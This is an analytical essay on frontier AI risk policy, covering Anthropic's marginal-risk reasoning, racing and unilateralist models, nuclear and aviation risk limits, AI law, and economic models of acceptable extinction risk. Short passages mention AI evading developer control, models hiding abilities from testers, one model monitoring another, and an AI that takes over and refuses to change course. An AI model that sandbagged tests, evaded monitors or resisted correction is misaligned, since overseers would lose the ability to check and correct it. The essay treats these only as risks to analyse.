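These commitments may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic didn't consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold.

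The first two commitments don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some are more careful than others. Anthropic would also struggle to get clear evidence that no other company is close, because companies keep some of their models private. It says it would strongly consider pausing even where no commitment applies, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

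### What the risk reports must say

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, it has to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks and why. It also has to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the company adds little to the total.

Further requirements apply if Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and justifies going ahead partly because other developers would pose much of that risk anyway. It must then disclose:

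- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how these comparisons affected its risk assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models in use or developing more capable ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If the argument about other developers plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

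Anthropic itself decides whether the absolute risk is high and whether the argument played a major role. Its overall ratings have never gone above "low", so these extra rules have presumably not applied yet.

### "A societal cost-benefit test"

In the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It considered only the benefits of its own position as a leading developer, leaving out those the industry would provide anyway. It grouped them under three headings:

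- **Useful deployments.** Anthropic gives nonprofits discounts of 70 to 75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days.
- **Safety practices.** It develops methods for aligning and securing models, and makes them cheap enough for competitors to copy and regulators to require.
- **Information.** It publishes what it learns about dangerous capabilities and advises governments.

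Anthropic didn't estimate the size of any of these benefits, so nobody can tell how much risk they would justify. Cheaper software for charities could hardly make up for even a small added risk of extinction. The case therefore depends mostly on the other two headings, where the main benefit is a reduction in risk. Anthropic says the benefits section will matter more if risks rise. (The next section but one covers attempts to weigh society-wide benefits against extinction risk.)

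Anthropic called the ways it can speed up competitors "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions about low risk. Competitors can train on its models' outputs, which it forbids, or work out its methods. Its commercial success also attracts investment and computing power to the whole industry. Anthropic isn't sure whether speeding up AI development is good or bad overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states.

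The August report reached the same conclusion about costs and benefits. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the benefits it lists, such as support for state safety laws and the restricted release of Mythos Preview, but thinks Anthropic obviously can't be objective about the result. He adds that competitors push harder when they are behind, and thinks Anthropic's lead has made OpenAI push much harder.

### How five small figures can hide a large risk

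Marginal risk is the difference between the total risk with a developer and the total risk without it. Suppose five developers together create a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. If any one of them leaves, the others take over its customers and hire its researchers, and the total risk falls to 9.8%. Each developer's marginal risk is then 0.2 percentage points.

The five figures add up to only 1 percentage point, although the total risk is 10%, because each calculation assumes that the other four developers carry on. If the developers leave one after another, each departure lowers the risk by more than the last, because fewer competitors remain to take the departing developer's place. The table continues the example with more invented numbers.

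| Developers remaining | Total risk | Reduction from the latest departure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | |
| 4 | 9.8% | 0.2 points |
| 3 | 9.4% | 0.4 points |
| 2 | 8.5% | 0.9 points |
| 1 | 6.5% | 2.0 points |
| 0 | 0% | 6.5 points |

If the developers are interchangeable, each one's average reduction over all possible orders of leaving is 2 points. These averages do add up to 10, so they might be a fair way to divide liability, but they don't predict what happens when one developer leaves and the rest stay.

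With 8 billion people alive, even a risk of 0.2 percentage points amounts to 16 million expected deaths, so a developer can't call its marginal risk negligible just because it is a fiftieth of the total.

The calculation should also include a developer's effects on its competitors. If its own systems add 0.2 points and its success speeds up competitors enough to add another 0.5, its marginal risk is 0.7 points. If its safety methods spread and reduce the risk from competitors by 0.5 points instead, its marginal risk is minus 0.3, so the developer makes the world safer. In its reports, Anthropic defines marginal risk as the risk its systems add beyond that from other developers' systems, and it discusses acceleration separately, though acceleration could easily be the larger effect.

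In Anthropic's policy, "absolute risk" means the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If some competitors are less careful, the industry's actual risk is higher.

### Parfit's miners and his two gunmen

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this kind of arithmetic in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Two of his examples support opposite conclusions here.

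In one example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go, a fifth person will take your place and the miners will still survive. If you counted your share of the rescue as 25 lives, you would stay, and the other ten people would die. You should go, because your presence on the platform makes no difference to the miners. This supports marginal reasoning. A developer that credits itself with removing 2 points of risk by leaving, when it would remove only 0.2, could give up something worth more than that smaller reduction.

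In the other example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter changed the outcome, so marginal reasoning seems to imply that neither acted wrongly. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself. By the same reasoning, all five developers can be responsible for the 10% risk although each adds only 0.2 points.

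The best argument for marginal reasoning is that a developer controls only its own decisions and should choose whichever leads to the safest world. If the most careful of the five developers paused and a careless competitor took its customers and staff, the risk might rise from 10% to 10.3%. In that case, a rule requiring the pause would spare the company responsibility for the risk but leave everyone else less safe. Parfit's example of the gunmen doesn't rebut this argument, because neither gunman could have made the victim safer by taking part.

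The best objection to it is that every developer can make the same argument. All five can correctly report a small marginal risk while the total stays at 10%, and none of them has a reason to stop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises a similar worry about including competitors' expected systems in the baseline, since each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

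Anthropic's definition of a marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but those risks depend on choices that other people can still change. Anthropic's chief executive makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build it. A pause by one company could also change what its competitors and governments do. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that might have prompted collective action.

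Evidence is mixed on whether competitors would press ahead if one company held back. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), some analysts think no leading company would slow down and give its rivals an advantage. Anthropic says in its prospectus that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. But in August Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. A company that assumes its competitors never hold back will therefore underestimate what its own restraint can achieve.

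Marginal risk is the right quantity for a single decision if the estimate includes how others would respond. It is a poor basis for a rule that all developers follow, because nobody is then responsible for the total risk. The estimate is also easy to skew, since nobody can observe what the world would be like without the developer, and the developer has a strong incentive to make that world look bad.

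### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can also create a large risk by honest mistake. Suppose that releasing a certain type of model would be a bad idea, and that each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

With twenty developers, it is 88%. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the group's behaviour depends on its most optimistic member, even if everyone means well. That member is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits or underestimated the dangers.

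The 41% figure assumes the developers' mistakes are independent. Developers use similar tests and read the same research, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all five always made their mistakes together, the chance would be only 10%.

Judging each release by the risk it adds can make the curse worse, because once one developer has released the model, the others can argue that their own versions add little risk. If the five developers decide independently, the expected number of mistaken releases is 0.5. If one release always leads the other four to follow, the expected number rises to about 2.

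Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that members of such a group share their evidence, give less weight to their own judgement, or defer to the group. If at least three of the five developers had to consider a model safe before its release, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 41% to about 0.9%. Requiring all five to agree would lower it further, but would let any one developer block a good model. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly considering a good model dangerous, the chance that at least one blocked it would be 41%.

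### A model of racing

The curse doesn't require competition, but competition also gives developers a reason to accept risks they recognise. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in their 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s.

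A team values winning safely at 1 and disaster at 0. It values a safe win by a competitor at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a competitor's safe win is as bad as disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Overtaking is then worth about s − d to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up will overtake if

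s − d > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > d/e.

The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above d/e without losing the race. Where d/e is 1 or more, it can be completely safe. The resulting chances of disaster are:

| Enmity (e) | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0% |

A larger lead makes the race safer because the leader can use it to take more precautions, which is roughly what Anthropic commits to do if it is clearly ahead. Lower enmity also helps, because the runner-up has less reason to skimp on safety to overtake the leader. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams can increase the danger, and so can giving teams more information about every team's capabilities.

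That last result raises a concern about Anthropic's policy, which calls for a published comparison with competitors if marginal risk becomes important to its case. Publishing how close the race is could encourage every developer to cut corners on safety. Publishing better evidence about safeguards might have the opposite effect, because a developer that trusts its competitors' safeguards has less to fear from losing. The model doesn't show which effect would be stronger, because it assumes a single race with one winner, no regulator, and safety work that never makes a product more attractive to customers.

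### Which baseline?

Even developers that agree to use marginal risk can report very different figures, because they have to choose what to compare their model with. Suppose a new release would bring the total risk to 10%. With invented baselines, the same release could have any of these marginal risks:

| What the developer compares the release with | Total risk in that case | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
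| A world without advanced AI | 0% | 10 points |
| All developers keeping their current models | 9% | 1 point |
| This developer leaving while the others carry on | 9.8% | 0.2 points |
| This developer keeping its previous model while the others carry on | 9.9% | 0.1 points |

Developers measure marginal risk against different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists human performance, earlier states of the world, the developer's own previous models and competitors' models. It compares marginal risk to a European transport rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. That rule keeps standards from slipping, whereas AI developers may repeatedly accept an increase in risk and measure the next increase from the new, higher level.

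Small increases like these compound, as on the growing path in the previous section. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make the overall risk from AI grow exponentially. The problem is worst when companies report only percentage increases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks.

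The same paper recommends using marginal risk mainly for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, because their earlier level of harm provides a comparison. An AI system escaping human control is a new danger, so it can only be compared across AI systems, and that kind of comparison is the most likely to drift.

Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company justify deployment by marginal risk relative to competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the framework down for this and noted that it gives no method for its "holistic" assessment of risk. Anthropic's policy is better in this respect because it requires the company to report absolute risk as well as marginal risk, but it sets no level of absolute risk at which the company must stop.

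## Numerical limits on acceptable risk in nuclear power, aviation and AI

Unlike Anthropic's policy, the rules in some older industries limit how much risk an activity should pose. British aviation officials wrote such limits into the standard for the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s, and British nuclear inspectors use them to judge power stations.

### Which accidents the existing limits cover

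In *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets two figures for the yearly chance that accidents at a site kill any particular person nearby. A risk above the higher figure is unacceptable, and a risk below the lower one is broadly acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* quotes both figures per plant-year, but ONR adds up the risk from every facility on a site, so two reactors on the same site share one limit. ONR has stricter figures for accidents that kill at least 100 people.

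The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft system failures, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

| Harm | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at a nuclear site kill one particular person nearby | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
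| Accidents at a nuclear site kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| One kind of catastrophic failure on an aircraft | about 1 in a billion per flight-hour | no second figure |

Neither regulator relies on the numbers alone. British law requires nuclear operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors use the figures mainly to decide where to concentrate. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps the figures but stresses that they have no legal status. A plant above the upper figure can stay open temporarily if its operator shows that no further improvement is practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk.

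For aircraft, a calculated risk below 1 in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates the failure can happen. The FAA also tells designers to assume any single part may fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and to make sure the aircraft survives.

### Why these limits don't carry over to extinction

A limit on each person's risk does little to prevent extinction. If a technology gives everyone a 1 in a million chance of dying each year, that could mean about 8,000 separate deaths a year, or a yearly 1 in a million chance that all 8 billion people die together. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and both would just meet ONR's lower figure.

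ONR's target for large accidents is more relevant, but its only category is "100 or more" deaths, so an accident that killed 100 people would count the same as one that killed everybody.

Scaling the limit by the number of deaths gives a very different figure. A 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing exactly 100 people is 0.001 expected deaths a year. To keep expected deaths that low for an event that would kill all 8 billion people, the yearly risk would have to be 1 in 8 trillion. Even this figure counts only people alive today, and it assumes that a death in a disaster that ends humanity is no worse than a death in an ordinary accident.

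The existing limits also allow for accidents. If an aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the FAA's limit, a fleet of such aircraft flying 10 million hours a year would have about one crash a year from these causes. The industry can tolerate a low rate of crashes partly because investigators can find the cause and engineers can fix the remaining aircraft. After an extinction, nobody would be left to do this.

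### Limits that people have proposed for AI

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, takes 1 in 10 million a year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. He reasons from this that the limit for extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, also reports 1 in 100 million for extinction, but 1 in a million for a meltdown.

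Russell's limits for extinction amount to between 8 and 80 expected deaths a year. They are much stricter than the unchanged nuclear limits, but at least 8,000 times looser than the 1 in 8 trillion above. He sets the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times lower than the limit for a meltdown, although extinction would kill far more than 100 times as many people. He may have meant only that the limit should be at least this strict.

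Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That multiplier implies a present risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. If the 25% risk that the article attributes to Dario Amodei fell entirely within the next ten years, it would be about 2.8% a year, which is 3 million to 28 million times Russell's limits. The multiplier therefore depends heavily on the period over which the risk is spread.

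Russell wants governments to choose the figures. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he asks them to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also consider regulators the most legitimate people to do this. They don't recommend a number themselves. They think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide anything alone, and suggest using a limit mostly to work out which capabilities should trigger which safeguards:

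1. Choose a risk limit for a particular kind of harm.
2. Map the ways in which a model could cause that harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.
4. Find safeguards that would bring the risk back below it.
5. Test models for that capability, and require the safeguards once a model has it.

For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that the limit is 1 in 10,000 and a model has a 1 in 100 chance of attempting a catastrophe. The limit then allows a success rate of at most 1 in 100 per attempt, so the developer would look for a test result that indicates this level of ability. This test is easier to run, but it is only as reliable as the guess about how likely the model is to make an attempt.

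Koessler and her co-authors argue that a limit makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after learning how large it is, and helps the company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers. But a company that must stay below a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates of risk. Whoever sets the limit also has to decide how much weight to give to benefits, the cost of safeguards and uncertainty about both.

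In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks what chance of extinction from a single model release would be acceptable. He considers 1 in 10^30 too small to worry about. At 1 in a million, the expected deaths number 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He doesn't declare that risk forbidden on that basis alone, because philosophers disagree about whether to trust calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

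Häggström also discusses a much higher figure from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development and calls this limit his "Faust parameter". Häggström keeps his own figure private, except to say that it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He mainly warns against applying the 2% to each release separately, because after 35 such releases humanity would more likely than not be extinct. If the 2% had to cover all 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

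Applying any of these limits would require an estimate of the risk. Nuclear engineers get theirs from probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, follow each one through the safeguards that might stop it, and add up the probabilities. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails 1 time in 1,000, that sequence adds 1 in a million to the yearly chance of an accident.

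Wisakanto and co-authors adapted this kind of analysis to AI in 2025. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes it, their method starts with aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and what it can act on, and traces pathways from these to harm. This could reveal dangers that a test of capabilities alone would miss, such as those created by giving a model access to new tools. But AI developers would have to fill in many of the probabilities by judgement, because they lack the long records of failures that engineers have for pumps and pipes.

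### What the law requires, and what companies have written

The law so far lets companies choose their own limits. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk, and a company can show that it complies by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under the Code, they must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what the model can do, and allow a safety margin. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They can include probability estimates in the tiers, but the Code sets no maximum probability.

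California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models used only inside the company. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

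- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An AI takeover would easily qualify, but a gradual loss of human influence with no single incident might not. The phrase "foreseeable and material" also doesn't set a minimum probability of harm.

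California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The fines may discourage companies from setting precise limits, because it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep risk below 1 in 10,000 than a promise to avoid "unacceptable" risk.

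That evaluation, which the nonprofit SaferAI published in December 2025, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practice in industries like aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest on defining how much risk it would accept, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. None of the 12 gave both a severity of harm and a maximum probability for it. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but didn't specify how likely that harm could be before it would stop. xAI gave figures for misuse but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, because it considered its thresholds in that area exploratory.

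Many of the capability thresholds were vague too. Companies wrote of "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon without defining "meaningful". OpenAI was more precise about AI self-improvement, where one of its thresholds is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

SaferAI's percentage scores involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped write one of the frameworks it scored, from the company G42. The scores also measure written commitments, so a company could be more careful in practice than its score suggests. But anyone can read the frameworks to check whether they state a probability.

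### Sharing one limit between many systems

Suppose a government allows a 1 in a million chance per year that AI causes human extinction, and companies are running 100 independent systems. If each system gets an equal share of that risk, its limit is 1 in 100 million per year.

The aviation limit came from a similar calculation. According to the FAA, British officials in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and attributed a tenth of them to faults in aircraft systems. They therefore wanted such faults to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours in total. Because analysing every hazard together was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each a rate of one per billion flight-hours. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, a European guidance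 document, states that the figure of 100 was arbitrary.

A total limit of 1 in a million can be divided among a hundred systems, at 1 in 100 million each, even if the systems share a cause of failure, such as a training method that every developer uses. The chance that at least one system fails can't exceed the sum of the individual risks, and it is lower if the systems tend to fail together. But this holds only if each system's estimate includes the shared causes, which are easy to miss when companies assess their systems one at a time.

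Suppose a system can cause a catastrophe only if two safeguards both fail in the same year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing that year. If the safeguards are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million, which equals the system's share of the government's limit. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, the risk is about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times that share. If this happens separately in each of the 100 systems, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000. If one flaw disables the safeguards on all 100 at once, the total is about 1 in 100,000, still ten times the government's limit.

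The government could reserve part of the limit for shared causes. If it reserved half, each system's own faults could contribute only 1 in 200 million, and all shared causes together only 1 in 2 million. It would then have to make somebody responsible for the reserved half, since no single company controls an industry-wide training method.

The FAA handles common causes more strictly. If an applicant can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure, and a single failure must not be catastrophic. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that used one copy of a model to monitor another would have to show that the two couldn't fail together, or assume that they would. The rule would apply whatever probability the developer had calculated. It may suit AI better than a numerical limit, because it is easier to find out whether two safeguards depend on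 the same model than to show that both fail only 1 time in 100 million.

Engineers can list the systems on an aircraft before it flies, but nobody knows how many advanced AI systems will be running in ten years. If the government fixes each system's limit at 1 in 100 million, the total allowed risk grows with the number of systems. To hold the total at 1 in a million, it would have to keep lowering that limit as the number grows.

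| Systems running | Total yearly risk if each has 1 in 100 million | Share of each if the total stays at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

Reducing the shares would be awkward, because a system that met its limit last year could exceed it this year just because a competitor had released another system. The government could instead issue a fixed number of permits, or hold back most of the limit for later systems. Holding some back seems sensible, because later systems will probably be more capable, which would make a small share harder to meet. British nuclear operators often set a quota for each facility on a site, and ONR then compares the sum of the quotas with its target for the whole site. A regulator could do the same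 for AI only if every developer reported its figures in the same units.

A yearly limit is also easy to get round when the danger comes from a one-time event. A company could spread a one-off risk of 1 in 10,000 over a century on paper and report it as 1 in a million a year. ONR warns its inspectors about this kind of argument, and under its draft, operators can't justify a period of high risk by its short duration alone or by averaging the risk over a longer time.

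### Can a limit work if nobody can check it?

No developer could show by experience that a system's yearly risk is below 1 in 100 million, since by the rule of three that would take about 300 million years of safe operation. A calculation couldn't show it either, because the chance that the safety argument is flawed could easily add more risk than the limit allows. Critics can reasonably call such a limit empty, since two companies with identical systems could report risks a thousandfold apart and nobody could prove either wrong. A company could pick a number just below the limit, and the public might mistake that number, like Compton's, for a measurement.

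Supporters of limits reply that the developer should have to prove that its system is safe enough. ONR requires nuclear operators to make a safety case before they get permission, and Koch reports that Russell wants the same for AI before deployment. Häggström agrees, and thinks that developers have so far utterly failed to show that the risk is small. Suppose the evidence shows only that a system's yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000, and the limit is lower than that. The company could release the system if the regulator had to prove that it exceeded the limit, but would have to wait if the burden of proof were on the company.

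This reply answers the charge that the limit is empty, but it also makes the exact figure much less important. A company that can demonstrate only a risk of 1 in 1,000 would fail a limit of either 1 in a million or 1 in a billion. For now, either limit would effectively ban any system that could plausibly cause extinction, and people who favour such a ban should defend it openly. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. A looser limit that developers might soon be able to meet, such as 1 in 1,000 a year, would avoid a ban but allow 8 million expected deaths annually.

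Regulators could also limit what a system can do. Under ONR's draft, inspectors may concentrate on the hazard itself where it is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. For AI, this would mean asking whether a model could copy itself to outside computers or design a pathogen, as Koessler and her co-authors recommend for now. Testers can partly answer such questions, although a model might hide its abilities. Once a model has the dangerous abilities, the developer again has to show that the model is very unlikely to use them, or that its safeguards would almost certainly stop it.

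## Models that weigh extinction risk against the benefits of AI

A fixed risk limit is the same for a system that would cure cancer as for one that would write slightly better advertisements. Some economists and philosophers have instead asked how much risk of extinction the benefits of AI could justify. Their answers range from almost none to 97%, mainly because they value extra income, longer lives and future people differently.

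### Jones's rule for a single decision

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who must either adopt a powerful AI or do without it. (A journal published the paper in 2024.) The AI has a probability d of killing everyone at once, and being dead has a value of zero. The planner should accept the risk if

(1 − d) × value of life with AI > value of life without AI.

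Put another way, d must be below 1 − (value without AI / value with AI).

To apply this rule, the planner has to compare the value of higher consumption with the value of staying alive. US estimates of what people will pay to avoid a risk of death imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. That is roughly six times average annual consumption per person, so Jones values a year of life today at six years of consumption.

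The planner also needs to know how fast well-being, which economists call utility, rises with consumption. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. Two common assumptions are:

- Logarithmic utility, 6 + ln c. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being.
- Utility with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, which is 7 − 1/c. Every doubling adds half as much as the one before, and well-being can never exceed 7.

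Both utility functions give 6 at today's consumption. If AI raised consumption tenfold, logarithmic utility would rise to 8.3, so the planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, utility would rise only to 6.9, and the limit would be about 13%. Even infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 14%.

### What Jones found

In Jones's fuller model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% a year with it. He also considers an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite, and cases in which it halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

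| Risk-aversion coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2, the limit for infinite consumption is 7.1%, about half the 14% in the simpler example. The limit is lower because AI adds less in this model, where people would get much richer even without it.

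With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists prefer coefficients of relative risk aversion above 1, the value that logarithmic utility implies. If they are right, higher income alone can justify a risk of only a few per cent.

Longer lives change how much extinction risk is acceptable because extra years lose value more slowly than extra money. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan and people cared equally about every year, they would break even at a 50% risk of extinction. Jones's planner cares slightly less about later years, so the highest risk it would accept for longer lives alone is about 25%.

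This result depends on the assumption that only AI can extend lives. Jones keeps the death rate without AI at 1% a year forever. If ordinary medicine would halve it within a century, AI would only bring the improvement forward, and the acceptable risk would be lower. The assumption matters most when he gives more weight to the distant future. With a coefficient of 2 and infinite consumption, this extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does. It seems odd that caring more about the future should justify a 91% risk of extinction. This happens because the planner is comparing AI with a future in which medicine never improves, and because Jones's fixed birth rate means that lower death rates make the population grow faster forever.

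Jones also works out how long a planner should keep running an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as the growth exceeds the risk times the value of a year of life, which is now 6 times a year's consumption. At a risk of 1% a year, the expected loss today is 6% of consumption, so the planner should continue. The loss grows as people get richer, because their lives become more valuable. With logarithmic utility, the planner stops after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and the total risk has reached a third. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. At a risk of 2% a year, the expected loss is already 12%, so the planner should never start.

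Jones made up the yearly risks to illustrate the model. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a tenth of the population as equally bad, since each person's risk is the same. Jones notes that many people would consider the first much worse, and they should use lower limits than his.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

The planner in that paper can't make the AI safer, but Jones (2025) assumes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that somebody will build it and asks how much to spend on lowering the risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a death risk of about 0.3%.

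In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of them.

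Spending 15.8% of GDP looks too high, even on Jones's own inputs. With GDP at $85,000 per person, it would cost each person about $134,000 over the decade. In return, each person's chance of dying would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. The March 2025 draft seems to mix units, measuring spending against ten years of income but the value of a life in single years of consumption. With matching units, optimal spending in the main example would be zero unless the initial risk were above about 2.4%. The simulations presumably have the same problem.

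Much of the case for spending could still hold after this correction. Many of the estimates in earlier sections are well above 2.4%, and the first safety projects may reduce risk by much more per dollar than Jones assumes. Giving some weight to future people would also make spending worthwhile at a lower risk. But the argument based on $100,000 a person shows only what removing the whole risk would be worth, and nobody knows how to spend money in a way that would remove all of it.

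### Growiec and Prettner's two ways to lose

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner first circulated a similar analysis in 2025. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They write p1 for the probability that such AI arrives, p2 for the probability that it then takes over the main decisions in society, and p3 for the probability that its goals are misaligned when it does. Even an AI that starts with good goals may fail to correct them as circumstances change, which has probability p4. The probability of doom is then

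p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

Their model differs from Jones's mainly in the second term. Jones treats the danger as a single risk taken at the start, but in their model an AI might serve people well for decades and then cause a disaster, for example by refusing to change course when its industries turn out to be poisoning the environment.

Two people with similar estimates of the risk of doom can also expect very different benefits. If the first person puts all four probabilities at 50%, the risk of doom is 19% and the chance of an AI-run economy with explosive growth that continues to benefit people is only 6%. If the second person is certain that such AI will arrive, and gives it an 80% chance of taking over and a 10% chance of each kind of failure, the risk of doom is 15% but the chance of that good outcome is 65%. The second person therefore has much more reason to go ahead.

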